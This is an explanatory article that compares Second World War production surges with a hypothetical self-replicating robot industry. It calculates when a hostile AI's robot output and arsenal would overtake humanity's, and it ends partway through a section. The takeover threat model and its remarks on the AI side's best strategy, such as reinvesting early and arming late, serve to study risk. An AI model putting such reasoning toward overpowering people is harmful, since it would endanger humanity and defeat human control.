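# Wartime production surges compared with the growth of a self-replicating robot industry

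## The two kinds of growth and why they are compared

Countries at war have multiplied their output of weapons within a few years by moving workers, factories and materials out of civilian use. Some researchers expect that robots will one day build more robots, along with the factories and power plants those robots need, and that such an industry could double in size repeatedly. Comparing these two kinds of growth bears on how long humanity could stay ahead by mobilizing if a hostile AI system commanded a small robot industry of this kind.

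Suppose a human side makes 100 armed drones a year. When war comes, it converts civilian plants and makes 200 drones in the first year, 300 in the second and 400 in the third. By then it has no more workers or plant to move, and output stays at 400. This is a *production surge*, a rapid rise in the output of war goods that a country achieves mainly by taking labour, plant and materials from civilian use. The *surge ceiling* (M) is the highest multiple of its starting output that the human side reaches and then holds, in this case 4. The *ramp time* (T) is the time it takes to reach that ceiling, in this case three years. Defence writers sometimes use "surge" more narrowly. An article in War on the Rocks on munitions for Ukraine, for example, distinguishes it from the mobilization of commercial firms. The comparison with robots requires the wider sense, which includes converted civilian plants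 such as car factories.

If a robot industry makes one such drone in the starting year, its output is 1% of the human side's output of the same goods. This fraction is its *starting share* (s). If it doubles its productive capacity every year, its *doubling time* (d) is one year.

| Year | Human output that year | Robot output that year | Human total so far | Robot total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
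| 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| 3 | 400 | 8 | 1,000 | 15 |
| 6 | 400 | 64 | 2,200 | 127 |
| 8 | 400 | 256 | 3,000 | 511 |
| 9 | 400 | 512 | 3,400 | 1,023 |
| 11 | 400 | 2,048 | 4,200 | 4,095 |
| 12 | 400 | 4,096 | 4,600 | 8,191 |

The robots' yearly output overtakes humanity's in year 9. The date when the two outputs are equal is the *flow crossover*. Humanity still has more than three times as many drones at that point and, if neither side loses any, keeps the larger arsenal until year 12. The date when the accumulated totals are equal is the *stock crossover*.

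In year 6 the robots make 64 drones to humanity's 400, so anyone counting drones would see a minor producer. The surge quadrupled human output but delayed the flow crossover by only two years. Without it, the robots would have passed humanity's 100 drones a year in year 7. The surge did give humanity a bigger arsenal in the meantime, with 3,400 drones by year 9 instead of 1,000.

### Why labour sets the ceiling

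A surge levels off because it redistributes what a country already has. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, describe how the Second World War redirected whole national economies, with car factories making military vehicles. They add that output dropped sharply once demand disappeared, so a wartime peak may sometimes reflect when governments stopped ordering rather than the most that industry could have made.

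Given time, a country can mine more ore and build more factories, but adding workers is harder. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), writes that "You cannot manufacture new workers." He sees the same limit on production in peacetime. The United States consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, and most of what it reinvests replaces worn-out equipment, because there would be nobody to staff additional factories.

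AI could raise the limit on human workers' output without removing it. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate what would happen if AI systems directed manual workers in real time, through phones or other sensors that the workers wear. They put the gain at roughly 2x from more productive workers, 3x from better-run organisations and 2x from office workers moving into manual jobs, or about tenfold overall. This increase would happen only once, because people can only work so efficiently.

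Growth by repeated doubling therefore needs machines that do all the physical work. A *self-replicating robot industry* is a set of robots, factories, mines and power plants that together can make all their own parts without human labour. No single robot has to copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar describe an array of machines, each making parts for others, in which only the array as a whole reproduces itself.

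To keep growing without more human workers, a robot industry must automate all of its tasks. Suppose robots can do nineteen of every twenty. Binder points out that workers freed from those nineteen could move to the remaining one, so production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That is still a limit, reached after a little over four doublings, and an industry that stopped there would have had only a very large surge. Binder expects engineers to have automated the last tasks by then. A robot industry at war with humanity would run short of workers sooner than he calculates, since most of the people who might do the remaining tasks would be on the other side.

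The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, debating her in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), doubts that the number will fall to a few thousand, even with millions of robots at work. He argues that if a robot in a Chilean mine can do 99% of a job, somebody still has to be at the mine to do the other 1%, and a modern economy has many such places.

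Even a fully automatic industry has a *construction lag*, the time between committing materials to a factory or power plant and its first output. Long lags lengthen the doubling time because the committed materials produce nothing until the plant is finished. If an industry doubles every year, a plant that takes two years to build starts operating when the industry is already four times as large as it was when construction began.

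### Measuring both sides in the same goods

Weapons output and total industrial output can grow at very different rates, so confusing them produces large errors. If a country with 1,000 units of industrial output, 20 of them weapons, shifts another 180 units from other goods to weapons, its weapons output rises tenfold while its total output stays the same.

A robot industry with 10 units of output is 1% the size of the country's industry, so it must grow a hundredfold to match it. To match the country's surged weapons output of 200 units, it must also grow a hundredfold if it puts a fifth of its output into arms, but only twentyfold if it puts in everything. Multiplying the hundredfold gap by the tenfold wartime surge gives a thousandfold, which is ten times too high because the gap is in total industry and the surge is in weapons alone. The comparison can use either total industry or weapons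 output, as long as it uses the same measure for both sides.

The drone example also leaves out the robot industry's choice between making weapons and expanding. Drones do not build factories, so capacity used to make them cannot be used for growth. Binder calculates that an automated economy able to double roughly every year would take 20 months to double if it reinvested only half of its output. The example holds best for an industry that devotes a small, constant share of its capacity to drones.

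Money is a poor measure for this comparison. If machines make everything, including more machines, prices collapse, and dollar values no longer track the quantity of goods. Binder counts physical output for that reason, and because military power depends on how much gets built.

### Where the growth argument comes from

Some of the tools for this comparison come from earlier work in economics. In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief developed the *input-output table*, a government record of what each industry buys from every other industry, such as the electricity, ore and machining used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. American military planners used his method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow if it reinvests all its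 output, known as the *von Neumann growth rate*. A rate of 0.7 a year means the economy doubles in about twelve months.

The worry about hostile AI came separately. In Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argued that AI systems need not be much cleverer than people to be dangerous, because they could come to outnumber humans and command more resources. Carl Shulman gave the industrial side of the argument in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He began with converting existing industry to make robots, citing America's conversion of civilian industry in the Second World War as the precedent. The world made hundreds of thousands of industrial robots and more than 60 million cars a year, and he estimated that the car industry, judged by the mass of machinery it produces, could make a billion human-sized robots a year. After that, he said, the interesting quantity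 is the time a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment takes to produce its own equivalent, which he thought could fall to months.

Two years later, Davidson and Hadshar named the process an *industrial explosion*, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing growth of physical production once machines can do all physical work. They also explicitly linked it to takeover, arguing that, other things equal, faster growth means AI could overthrow humanity sooner, since many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure under AI control. They called their paper a rough research note and said they were less confident than usual in its methods. In 2026, Binder gave the argument a stronger basis by computing von Neumann growth rates from American input-output tables. *The AI industrial explosion, part 1* gives the technical detail.

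These authors broadly agree that a doubling time of around a year is plausible, but their views should not be counted as independent. Shulman and Karnofsky both had ties to Open Philanthropy. Binder's project began with Karnofsky, and Davidson commented on drafts of it. Forethought thanks Binder in its note for suggesting one of the two estimation methods it uses. Few people work on this subject. In the podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill estimate that it gets about 1% of the attention given to rapid growth in AI's cognitive abilities.

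No self-replicating robot industry exists, so nobody has observed one double. People build today's robots in ordinary factories, and Binder himself writes that the factories and machines for automating production have yet to appear. Estimates of the doubling time come from prices, capital stocks and input-output tables, whereas the ceiling on wartime surges comes from the historical record. Davidson and Hadshar's note gives the initial doubling time as about a year in one passage and "a few years" in another.

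### Two expectations

Many people initially expect humanity to have a long lead. It starts from a vastly larger base, as Denain and Rivière estimate that the world made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. It has also mobilized before, and it could build its own robots. Physical industries also tend to grow more slowly than their promoters expect. Lee gives the example of a firm whose sidewalk delivery robots seemed to him, six years ago, about to be everywhere. The firm has grown a good deal since, but its robots are still not everywhere. He thinks getting from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable machines would take 10 to 20 years. Most economists also expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at most, although Binder thinks they are tacitly forecasting that full automation will not happen.

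The opposing expectation is that the size of the lead hardly matters, because a robot industry that keeps doubling overtakes any fixed multiple after a few more doublings. The robots need a little over three doublings to make up for a tenfold surge. The same arithmetic applies between countries, where Binder writes that a two-year head start "means four times the production". On this view, mobilization gives the human side some time and a stock of weapons, which it has to use before it is outnumbered.

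Part of this disagreement is about when such an industry could exist. Cotra thinks AI that can sustain and expand itself without people is more likely than not within 10 years, while Lee's median is 50 years. The date is a separate question from who would win the race afterwards, so someone could accept Lee's estimate and still believe that human mobilization would fail against a robot industry once it was running.

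The robot industry's doubling time affects the race far more than the height of the surge does. Raising the surge's ceiling from threefold to tenfold gives the human side less than two doubling times more. Lengthening the doubling time from one year to three moves the flow crossover in the drone example from about year 9 to about year 26.

The starting share is harder to estimate because it depends on how the hostile industry was built. In Shulman's account, people help build the first large wave of robots. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, likewise imagines car factories switching to making robots within months, according to Luisa Rodriguez's summary of his view. An AI system that turned on humanity only after people had built it such an industry would start with more than 1%. If it started at 25 drones a year and humanity at 100, its output would match humanity's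 in year 4, a year after the surge peaked.

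## Calculating the crossover date

In the drone example, robots that started with 1% of human output caught up with human production shortly before year 9, and those that started with 25% did so in year 4. A short formula gives the crossover date for any starting share, doubling time and surge ceiling.

Let human output be 1 at the start. It rises to M over the ramp time T and then stays there. The robot industry's output starts at s and doubles every d, so after a time t it is

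s × 2^(t/d).

At the flow crossover this equals M, so the robot industry has to grow by a factor of M/s. The number of doublings this takes is the base-2 logarithm of M/s, or log₂(M/s). Each doubling takes d, so the flow crossover comes at

t = d × log₂(M/s).

Suppose the robots start at 1% of humanity's pre-surge output and humanity manages a tenfold surge. The robots then have to grow a thousandfold to catch up, which takes almost exactly ten doublings (a factor of 1,024). That is 5 years if the robot industry doubles every six months, or 10 years if it doubles every twelve.

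The formula holds only if the surge has finished by the crossover date (t is at least T). Before the surge finishes, human output is still below M and the robots need less growth to match it. The table gives the formula's results in years. Asterisks mark dates that fall within a three-year ramp and are therefore somewhat too late. A ceiling of 1 means human output does not surge.

| Starting share (s) | Surge ceiling (M) | d = 3 months | d = 6 months | d = 12 months | d = 24 months |
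|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 0.1% | 3 | 2.9* | 5.8 | 11.6 | 23.1 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 | 26.6 |
| 1% | 1 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 3 | 2.1* | 4.1 | 8.2 | 16.5 |
| 1% | 10 | 2.5* | 5.0 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 10% | 3 | 1.2* | 2.5* | 4.9 | 9.8 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.7* | 3.3 | 6.6 | 13.3 |

Several rows are identical apart from the asterisks because only the ratio M/s matters. For example, a tenfold surge with robots starting at 1% gives the same crossover date as no surge with robots starting at 0.1%.

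### What moves the date

Halving the doubling time halves the time to each crossover date in the table. The other two quantities matter much less, since doubling the starting share or halving the surge ceiling brings the crossover forward by only one doubling time.

The crossover date is therefore more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting share. With a 1% start, a tenfold surge and yearly doubling, the crossover comes after ten years. If the starting share is off by a factor of ten in either direction, the crossover could come anywhere from 6.6 to 13.3 years after the start. If the doubling time is off by only a factor of two, the range is 5 to 20 years. If the industry doubled every six months, humanity would need a ten-thousandfold surge to keep the crossover at ten years.

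A surge that multiplies conventional industry's output by M delays the crossover by d × log₂(M), where d is the robot industry's doubling time. The delay is about 1.6 doubling times for a threefold surge and 3.3 for a tenfold one, however small the robot industry is at the start, as long as the ramp ends before the crossover. A tenfold surge therefore delays the crossover by about 20 months if the robot industry doubles every six months, and by about 40 months if it doubles every twelve. If the robot industry starts at 1% of conventional industry's pre-surge output, slowing its doubling time from 12 months to 18 would delay the crossover by as much as a tenfold surge.

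People tend to misjudge exponential growth, and the way the numbers are presented affects how often they do. In an experiment in *Intuition and exponential growth*, people estimated how many cases of a disease a country would have after 30 days. Of those told that cases grew by 9% a day, 65% guessed too low, compared with 41% of those told the equivalent doubling time. In a related experiment in *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, people who saw daily growth rates drastically underestimated the benefit of slowing the spread. Someone who made the same mistake about robots would undervalue slowing their doubling, which is a reason to state the value of a surge in months gained.

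The second part of Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* contains a similar calculation for peacetime. Investors divert a fixed fraction of a country's output each year into a fully automated sector, which reinvests everything it makes. The existing economy stays about the same size, so in effect M is 1. If investors divert 13% of GDP, roughly what the United States now spends on buildings, equipment and housing, the automated sector matches the rest of the economy after about five years. If they divert only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. Reducing investment by a factor of 130 delays the crossover by only about seven years because 130 is about seven doublings and the sector doubles in roughly a year.

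The same work puts the von Neumann growth rate of an automated American economy at 0.53 a year if machines run as much as they do now and 0.71 if they run around the clock. Dividing 0.693, the natural log of 2, by these rates gives doubling times of 16 and 12 months. If the robot industry starts at 1% of conventional output and a surge raises conventional output tenfold, the crossover comes after 13 years at the slower rate and a little under 10 at the faster one.

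An industry may not reach its steady rate immediately. Today's American economy makes too few machines and too little metal for rapid growth, so it would first have to build up those industries. *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that, even with machines running around the clock, energy production would take 2.4 years to double once and 4.9 years to double three times. At the steady rate, three doublings would take 2.9 years. This slow start adds about two years to the crossover date, regardless of the starting share and the surge ceiling. A hostile robot industry would lose less time if its builders had designed it for growth from the start.

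The crossover date also depends on how the robot industry divides its output between weapons and growth. Suppose a robot industry making only weapons could match 1% of humanity's weapons output. If it first reinvests everything, doubles yearly and then switches entirely to weapons, it can match human weapons output even after a tenfold surge in about ten years. If it instead puts half its output into weapons from the start, it begins at 0.5% and, using Binder's figure for an economy that reinvests half, doubles only every 20 months, so the crossover comes after about 18 years. A robot industry that expected a long contest would therefore do better to make few weapons early on. Retooling would take time, so the switch would actually come somewhat later than calculated here.

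### Crossovers during the ramp

While humanity's output is still rising, the speed at which the robot industry catches up depends on the difference between their growth rates. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) makes the same point about national economies. If American output is eight times British output and both grow at the same exponential rate, the ratio stays at eight.

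The ramp can also be treated as growth at a steady rate. A country that multiplies its output tenfold in three years grows by a factor of 2.15 a year, which is a doubling every 10.8 months. A threefold surge over the same period is growth by a factor of 1.44 a year, or a doubling every 22.7 months. Output of individual weapons has grown at comparable rates. Denain and Rivière find that in the Second World War, American output of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year (doubling roughly every 8 months) and Soviet output of tanks grew 1.9-fold (every 13 months). Since the invasion of Ukraine, American and European output of artillery shells has grown 1.7-fold a year (roughly every 16 months).

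A robot industry that doubles every year grows more slowly than human output during a tenfold surge over three years. If it starts at 1% of human output, it is eight times larger after three years, but human output is ten times larger, so the robot industry has fallen to 0.8% of human output. Human output stops rising once the surge ends, and the robots need about seven more doublings to match it, so they catch up in year ten. If human output only triples over the first three years, the robot industry grows faster than human output from the start and reaches 2.7% of it by the end of year three.

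For a robot industry to catch up during the ramp, it has to double much faster than humanity does. In the time T, human output doubles log₂(M) times, so it doubles log₂(M)/T times a year. The robots double 1/d times a year. They start log₂(1/s) doublings behind and close the gap at the difference between the two rates, so the crossover comes at

t = log₂(1/s) / (1/d − log₂(M)/T).

If the robots start at 1% of human output, they are 6.6 doublings behind. If their output doubles every three months, it doubles four times a year, while human output growing tenfold over three years doubles 1.1 times a year. The gap closes by 2.9 doublings a year, and the robots match human output after 2.3 years, slightly before the 2.5 years in the table. By then, human output is a little under six times its starting level.

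The same formula corrects the other marked cells. The largest change is for a 10% start, a tenfold surge and doubling every three months, where the crossover comes after 1.1 years instead of 1.7. The other corrections are about three months or less. If the formula gives a negative date or one later than T, the robots do not catch up during the ramp and the first formula applies. To overtake a tenfold, three-year surge before it ends, an industry that started at 1% would have to double at least once every 3.6 months.

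It is doubtful that anything as complex as an industrial economy could double every three months, partly because factories take time to build. Suppose an industry would double every three months if its factories could start work as soon as it committed the materials. If each factory instead takes six months to build, the industry can double only every six months. At that pace, the factories opening today were started when the industry was half its present size, so new capacity arrives at half the rate it would without the lag. The same six-month lag has a smaller effect on an industry that would otherwise double every year, lengthening its doubling time to about 16 months. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* reaches the same general result, that the lag dominates the growth rate once it is as long as the doubling time. The three-month column of the table therefore requires very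 fast construction as well as very productive machines.

### When the stockpiles are equal

Finding the stock crossover means adding up each side's output over time. It is convenient to measure both totals in years of humanity's starting output. During a ramp at a steady rate, humanity makes T × (M − 1)/ln(M), where ln is the natural logarithm. For a tenfold surge over three years, this comes to 11.7 years' worth of starting output. After that it adds 10 every year, so by year t its total is

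11.7 + 10 × (t − 3).

The robots' total is

1.44 × s × d × (2^(t/d) − 1),

with d in years. The factor 1.44 is 1/ln(2) and comes from adding up a quantity that doubles at a steady rate. No simple formula gives the date when the two totals are equal, but trying successive values of t finds it quickly. With a 1% start and a doubling time of six months, both totals are about 45 at 6.3 years. The flow crossover in this case comes at 5.0 years, so humanity keeps the larger stockpile for another 16 months.

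The next table gives both dates for other doubling times, with the same 1% start and tenfold surge over three years. The last column compares the two stockpiles at the flow crossover.

| Doubling time | Flow crossover (years) | Stock crossover (years) | Robot stockpile as a share of humanity's at flow crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2.3 | 2.9 | 33% |
| 6 months | 5.0 | 6.3 | 23% |
| 12 months | 10.0 | 12.9 | 18% |
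| 24 months | 19.9 | 26.1 | 16% |

The robots' stockpile is small at the flow crossover because they made most of it recently. An industry that doubles every six months makes about half of its total output to date in the latest six months, so its stockpile never much exceeds eight or nine months of production at the current rate. Humanity's stockpile contains two years of output at the ceiling, plus everything it made on the way up.

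This also means that the robots' stockpile grows very quickly once they are ahead. By the stock crossover at 6.3 years, they are making six times as much a year as humanity. A large arsenal from before the contest makes little difference. If humanity began with weapons equal to twenty years of its starting output, the stock crossover would move from 6.3 years to 6.6.

The surge delays the stock crossover by about as much as it delays the flow crossover. Without the surge, the totals would be equal after 4.7 years. After five years, humanity has stockpiled about 32 years' worth of its starting output with the surge, compared with 5 years' worth without it.

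Military planners have long made a similar distinction between stocks and output. In what the U.S. Army calls "D to P" planning, a country relies on the supplies it holds on the first day of a war (D-day) and what it produces from then until the day production equals consumption (P-day). This is a compromise between stockpiling huge quantities in the hope of winning before they run out and producing at wartime rates in peacetime, which could bankrupt a country. Stocks in D-to-P planning cover the period before production catches up, whereas humanity in a contest with a robot industry would need its stockpile most after the flow crossover, when its production had fallen behind for good. These totals do not account for weapons lost in fighting, which could change the result considerably.

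### Starting the surge late

The flow crossover formula includes the height of the surge but not its start date. If robots start at 1% of humanity's original output and double every six months, they reach ten times that output after 5.0 years. A tenfold surge that begins immediately reaches its ceiling after three years, and one that begins a year late reaches it after four. In both cases humanity is already at its ceiling when robot output reaches that level, so the crossover date is the same.

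However, delaying the surge by a year shrinks the stockpile, because it replaces a year of production at the ceiling with a year at the old rate. With a tenfold surge, the loss equals nine years of output at the starting rate. Humanity has about 23 units at the flow crossover instead of 32, and the stock crossover comes at 6.1 years instead of 6.3. With a two-year delay, humanity has about 14 units by year five, less than half as many as with an immediate surge.

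Two years is also about as long as humanity can wait in this case without bringing the flow crossover forward. With a three-year delay, robot output matches human output after 3.7 years, before human output has doubled, and then stays ahead because it grows faster than the surge. If humanity waits longer than 3.3 years, robot output overtakes human output before the surge begins. If the robot industry doubled yearly, humanity could wait almost seven years and the flow crossover would still come at year ten, but humanity would have made only about 19 units by then instead of 81.

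## What the statistics of the Second World War show

The Second World War is the best source of a figure for the surge ceiling in the crossover formulas, because every large industrial economy mobilized within a few years of the others and kept records of its output. In 1946 Raymond Goldsmith, a former head of the economics and planning division at the U.S. War Production Board, published estimates of the major powers' output of combat munitions, which the economic historian Mark Harrison reproduces in *Resource mobilization for World War II* (1988).

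Goldsmith valued tanks, aircraft and artillery shells at 1944 American munitions prices so that he could add them together. His totals therefore measure the volume of weapons, regardless of what each government paid. This works better than counting weapons. Official figures reprinted in the historian Alan Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* show that the number of American military aircraft built rose by 12% between 1943 and 1944, while their combined airframe weight rose by 47%, because factories were making more heavy bombers and far fewer light trainers.

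The table shows yearly output in billions of 1944 dollars. The last two columns show the ratio of 1943 output to 1940 output and the ratio of 1944 output to 1941 output.

| Country | 1935–39 (average) | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Multiple, 1940–43 | Multiple, 1941–44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 20 | 38 | 42 | 25 | 9.3 |
| Britain | 0.5 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
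| Soviet Union | 1.6 | 5 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 14 | 16 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Germany | 2.4 | 6 | 6 | 8.5 | 13.5 | 17 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| Japan | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | 4.5 | 3.0 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | – | 3.0 |
| All six | 5.2 | 17 | 28 | 53 | 82.5 | 93.5 | 4.9 | 3.3 |

The six countries' combined output grew 4.9-fold between 1940 and 1943, and 3.3-fold between 1941 and 1944. Much of that growth came from the United States, without which the multiples are 2.9 and 2.2.

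American munitions output grew 25-fold from 1940 to 1943 but only ninefold from 1941 to 1943, because it tripled between 1940 and 1941. From the late 1930s to 1944, American output grew 140-fold and German output only sevenfold. Yet the United States made just two and a half times as many munitions as Germany in 1944. The rest of the difference in growth arises because Germany had been making eight times as much as the United States before the war. Small starting figures also make the multiples imprecise. Goldsmith seems to have rounded the American figure for 1940 to the nearest half-billion. If so, the true multiple for 1940–43 could be anywhere from 22 to 30.

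The flow crossover, where the robots' annual munitions output matches the country's peak, depends only on the ratio of the surge ceiling to the starting share, so the choice of starting year matters less than it seems to. Suppose a robot industry can initially make $0.15 billion of munitions a year. That is 10% of American output in 1940, which grew 28-fold by 1944. It is only 3.3% of American output in 1941, but the remaining surge from that year is 9.3-fold. In both cases the robots must grow 280-fold, or a little over eight doublings, to match the American peak. It is an error to combine the American surge from 1940 with a starting share measured against a country that is already well armed.

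### The share of output given to war

A simple identity explains why the American multiple was so large:

weapons multiple = (final share of output given to war ÷ starting share) × growth of total output.

Gropman's *U.S. Production in World War II* (1996) shows American war outlays rising from less than 2% of national output in 1939 to 40% in 1944, at least a twentyfold increase in their share. Gropman's longer *Industrial Mobilization* reports that total output grew by 52% over the same years. Together, these figures imply that war outlays grew about thirtyfold (20 × 1.52), or almost five doublings, of which more than four came from the increase in share.

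Growth still mattered more than this suggests. If American output in 1939 is counted as 100 units, 2 went to war and 98 to everything else. In 1944 the United States produced 152 units, with 61 for war and 91 for everything else, so civilian output fell by only 7%. Without the growth, giving 40% to war would have left civilians with 60 units. Harrison estimates that growth in national income supplied about two-thirds of the increase in war outlays in the United States, about half in Britain and at most a third in Germany. Soviet national income fell by more than two-fifths between 1940 and 1942, so the whole increase in Soviet war outlays had to come from civilian use.

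Harrison's later survey in *The economics of World War II* (1998) gives war shares and total output for the other powers. The table shows the result of applying the identity to 1940–43, alongside Goldsmith's munitions figures. The British and Japanese shares are at current prices and the others at constant prices.

| Country | War share, 1940 | War share, 1943 | Growth of total output | Implied multiple of military spending | Multiple of munitions output |
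|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 2% | 43% | 1.48 | 32 | 25 |
| Britain | 44% | 55% | 1.14 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| Soviet Union | 17% | 61% | 0.73 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Germany | 40% | 70% | 1.10 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| Japan | 22% | 43% | 1.01 | 2.0 | 4.5 |

The multiples for munitions output and military spending differ because military spending also covers pay, food and construction. The identity is exact for weapons only if the shares count weapons alone. The two multiples are still close for the Soviet Union and Germany, but British munitions output tripled while military spending rose by less than half. Harrison's earlier article shows British munitions spending falling relative to soldiers' pay over those years, so a shift from pay to weapons cannot explain the difference. More likely, weapons became cheaper to make, and some of the money spent in 1940 went on plant and on weapons that factories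 finished later.

The differences between countries come mostly from the share of output each already gave to war at the start. In 1940 that share was 40% or more in Britain and Germany, and a share of 40% can rise at most 2.5-fold even if civilians get nothing, whereas the United States still had almost its whole economy left to convert.

The share of national income that a country can devote to war depends partly on outside help. Harrison's 1988 article estimates that in 1943 the Soviet Union used resources worth 76% of its national income for war, but foreign supplies covered part of that, and the domestic effort came to 58%. For Germany, which drew on conquered territory, the figures were 76% and 60%, and for Britain 57% and 47%. If the human side in a contest with robots is all of humanity, it has no outside supplier, so the domestic figures are the relevant ones. They peaked at 47%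 in Britain, 54% in the United States, 60% in Germany and 66% in the Soviet Union. These are shares of net national income, which is why the American figure is higher than the share of gross output, about 40%. Harrison doubts that the Soviet Union could have kept up its 1942 peak for more than a year.

The same statistics show roughly how long a surge takes. In their fastest two years, the Soviet Union moved 44% of its output from civilian to military use, Japan 43%, Britain 38%, the United States a little over 30%, Germany 29% and Italy 15%. Most of a surge can therefore happen in two or three years if the factories and designs are ready.

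### Conversion, idle labour and new plant

Gropman's *U.S. Production in World War II* disputes the popular idea that American industry performed a production miracle by comparing the war with an ordinary peacetime expansion. American industrial output grew by 38% between 1921 and 1924 and by 45% between 1941 and 1944. With one more year added to each period, the peacetime increase was 53% and the wartime increase was 25%. The comparison favors the 1920s because 1921 was the bottom of a sharp recession, but it still supports his main point that the enormous increase in weapons did not require an enormous increase in total production.

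Most of the weapons came from converting civilian industry. According to Harrison's 1988 article, engineering, metalworking, shipbuilding, chemicals and armaments together employed 8.4% of American workers in 1940 and 19% in 1943. That share slightly more than doubled while munitions output rose 25-fold. Many of the people who made weapons in 1943 had worked in the same industries before the war, making civilian goods.

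The Depression had also left a large reserve of labour. Unemployment fell from 8.1 million in 1940 to 670,000 in 1944, and manufacturing employment rose from 10.2 million in 1939 to 16.6 million in 1944. Many women took paid work for the first time, but the United States still used less of its reserve than other countries did. According to Gropman, the proportion of women who stayed at home was about twice as high as in Britain or the Soviet Union.

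Converting existing factories would not have been enough on its own, and the government paid for many new ones. Spending on factory construction rose from about $2 billion in 1940 to more than $4 billion in 1941 and almost $8.5 billion in 1942. Floor space for making aircraft grew from 13 million square feet before the war to more than 167 million in 1943. Alexander Field (2025), in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*, calculates that government-owned plant added 8% to privately owned manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. Building this plant used steel, machinery and workers that could have gone into weapons immediately, so planners gave up some early output for more later. Construction spending began to fall after the third quarter of 1942, well before weapons output peaked.

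Some of this building was wasted. Harrison describes new defence plants in Britain and the United States that stood idle for lack of workers or materials. He thinks such cases were unusual in Britain, but they illustrate what happens when a country builds factories faster than it can staff them.

Gropman also argues that American output was about what a pre-war analyst should have expected. Even in the depressed years 1936–38, the United States made 32% of the world's manufactured goods, three times Germany's share, and no enemy bombed its factories. According to figures he cites from the historian Paul Koistinen, German workers produced 41% as much per hour as Americans in manufacturing before the war and 48% as much in munitions in 1944. British and Soviet workers also came somewhat closer to American levels in munitions than they had in peacetime manufacturing. America's advantage lay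 in its size, its safety, and how much of its economy was still available to convert to war production.

### Productivity in wartime

If factories become much more efficient under the pressure of war, production could rise more than it would from conversion alone. Economists disagree about whether this happened in the United States.

In *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, Field (2023) finds that total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) in American manufacturing fell by 3.7% a year between 1941 and 1944. It had risen by about 3% a year between 1929 and 1941. Firms had to switch suddenly to products they had little experience of making. Shortages interrupted production, and manufacturers hoarded materials in case they ran out.

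The wartime estimates are uncertain, as Field acknowledges. Governments controlled prices, and bombers were not sold on an open market, so the value of output is hard to measure. By 1944, statisticians were estimating more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production from hours worked, scaled up by assumed gains in productivity. This may partly explain why accounts of the boom differ so much. Gropman writes in one text that American industrial output doubled between 1939 and 1945, and in the other that it tripled between 1939 and 1944. Field puts more weight on his comparison of 1941 with 1948, both of which he treats as peacetime years for the economy. Productivity fell by 1.4% a year over that period. The economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by Field's argument.

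*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2024) finds that productivity rose on American aircraft production lines when the government ordered more planes. The military sent orders to the plants it expected to perform well, so a correlation between orders and productivity would not by itself show that larger orders raised productivity. The need for bombers or fighters, however, changed with military strategy and had little to do with any one plant's efficiency. Ilzetzki therefore predicts demand at each plant from the output of all the other plants making the same broad type of aircraft.

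In the working-paper version, Ilzetzki (2023) estimates that each additional 1% of demand raised productivity by about a third of a percent, so about two-thirds of the extra output had to come from more labour and equipment. At plants already working close to capacity, productivity grew by 60% to 100% more over the following year than at other plants in response to the same increase in demand. Plants under this pressure were more likely to replace nearly handmade production with assembly lines. They also passed work to subcontractors and did more to keep absenteeism down.

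The two findings are compatible, because Ilzetzki follows a given aircraft model at a given plant and Field follows manufacturing as a whole. Field's example is a switch from the B-24 bomber to the larger B-29. Costs fall steadily while a plant makes B-24s, jump when it changes over to B-29s, and then start to fall again. Costs are therefore falling at almost any moment, yet the plant may be no more productive at the end than it was at the beginning. Whether productivity has risen depends on how many B-24s a B-29 is worth. A B-29 cost about three times as much and could fly further with a heavier load, but no market ever set its value. Goldsmith avoids the question by valuing each weapon at its 1944 price.

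The dispute makes fairly little difference to the surge ceiling. Field's decline of 3.7% a year comes to about a tenth over three years, while the share of American output going to war rose at least twentyfold. Learning at individual plants may have mattered more for a single product. In May 1940 President Roosevelt called for 50,000 aircraft, and the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets judged that the country lacked the capacity to make them. In 1944 alone it made nearly twice that number, so forecasts of a surge ceiling made before the surge can be far too low.

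### Why output levelled off

Munitions output in the six countries grew by 89% in 1942, 56% in 1943 and 13% in 1944. Growth slowed for different reasons in different places, and only some of those reasons were physical limits.

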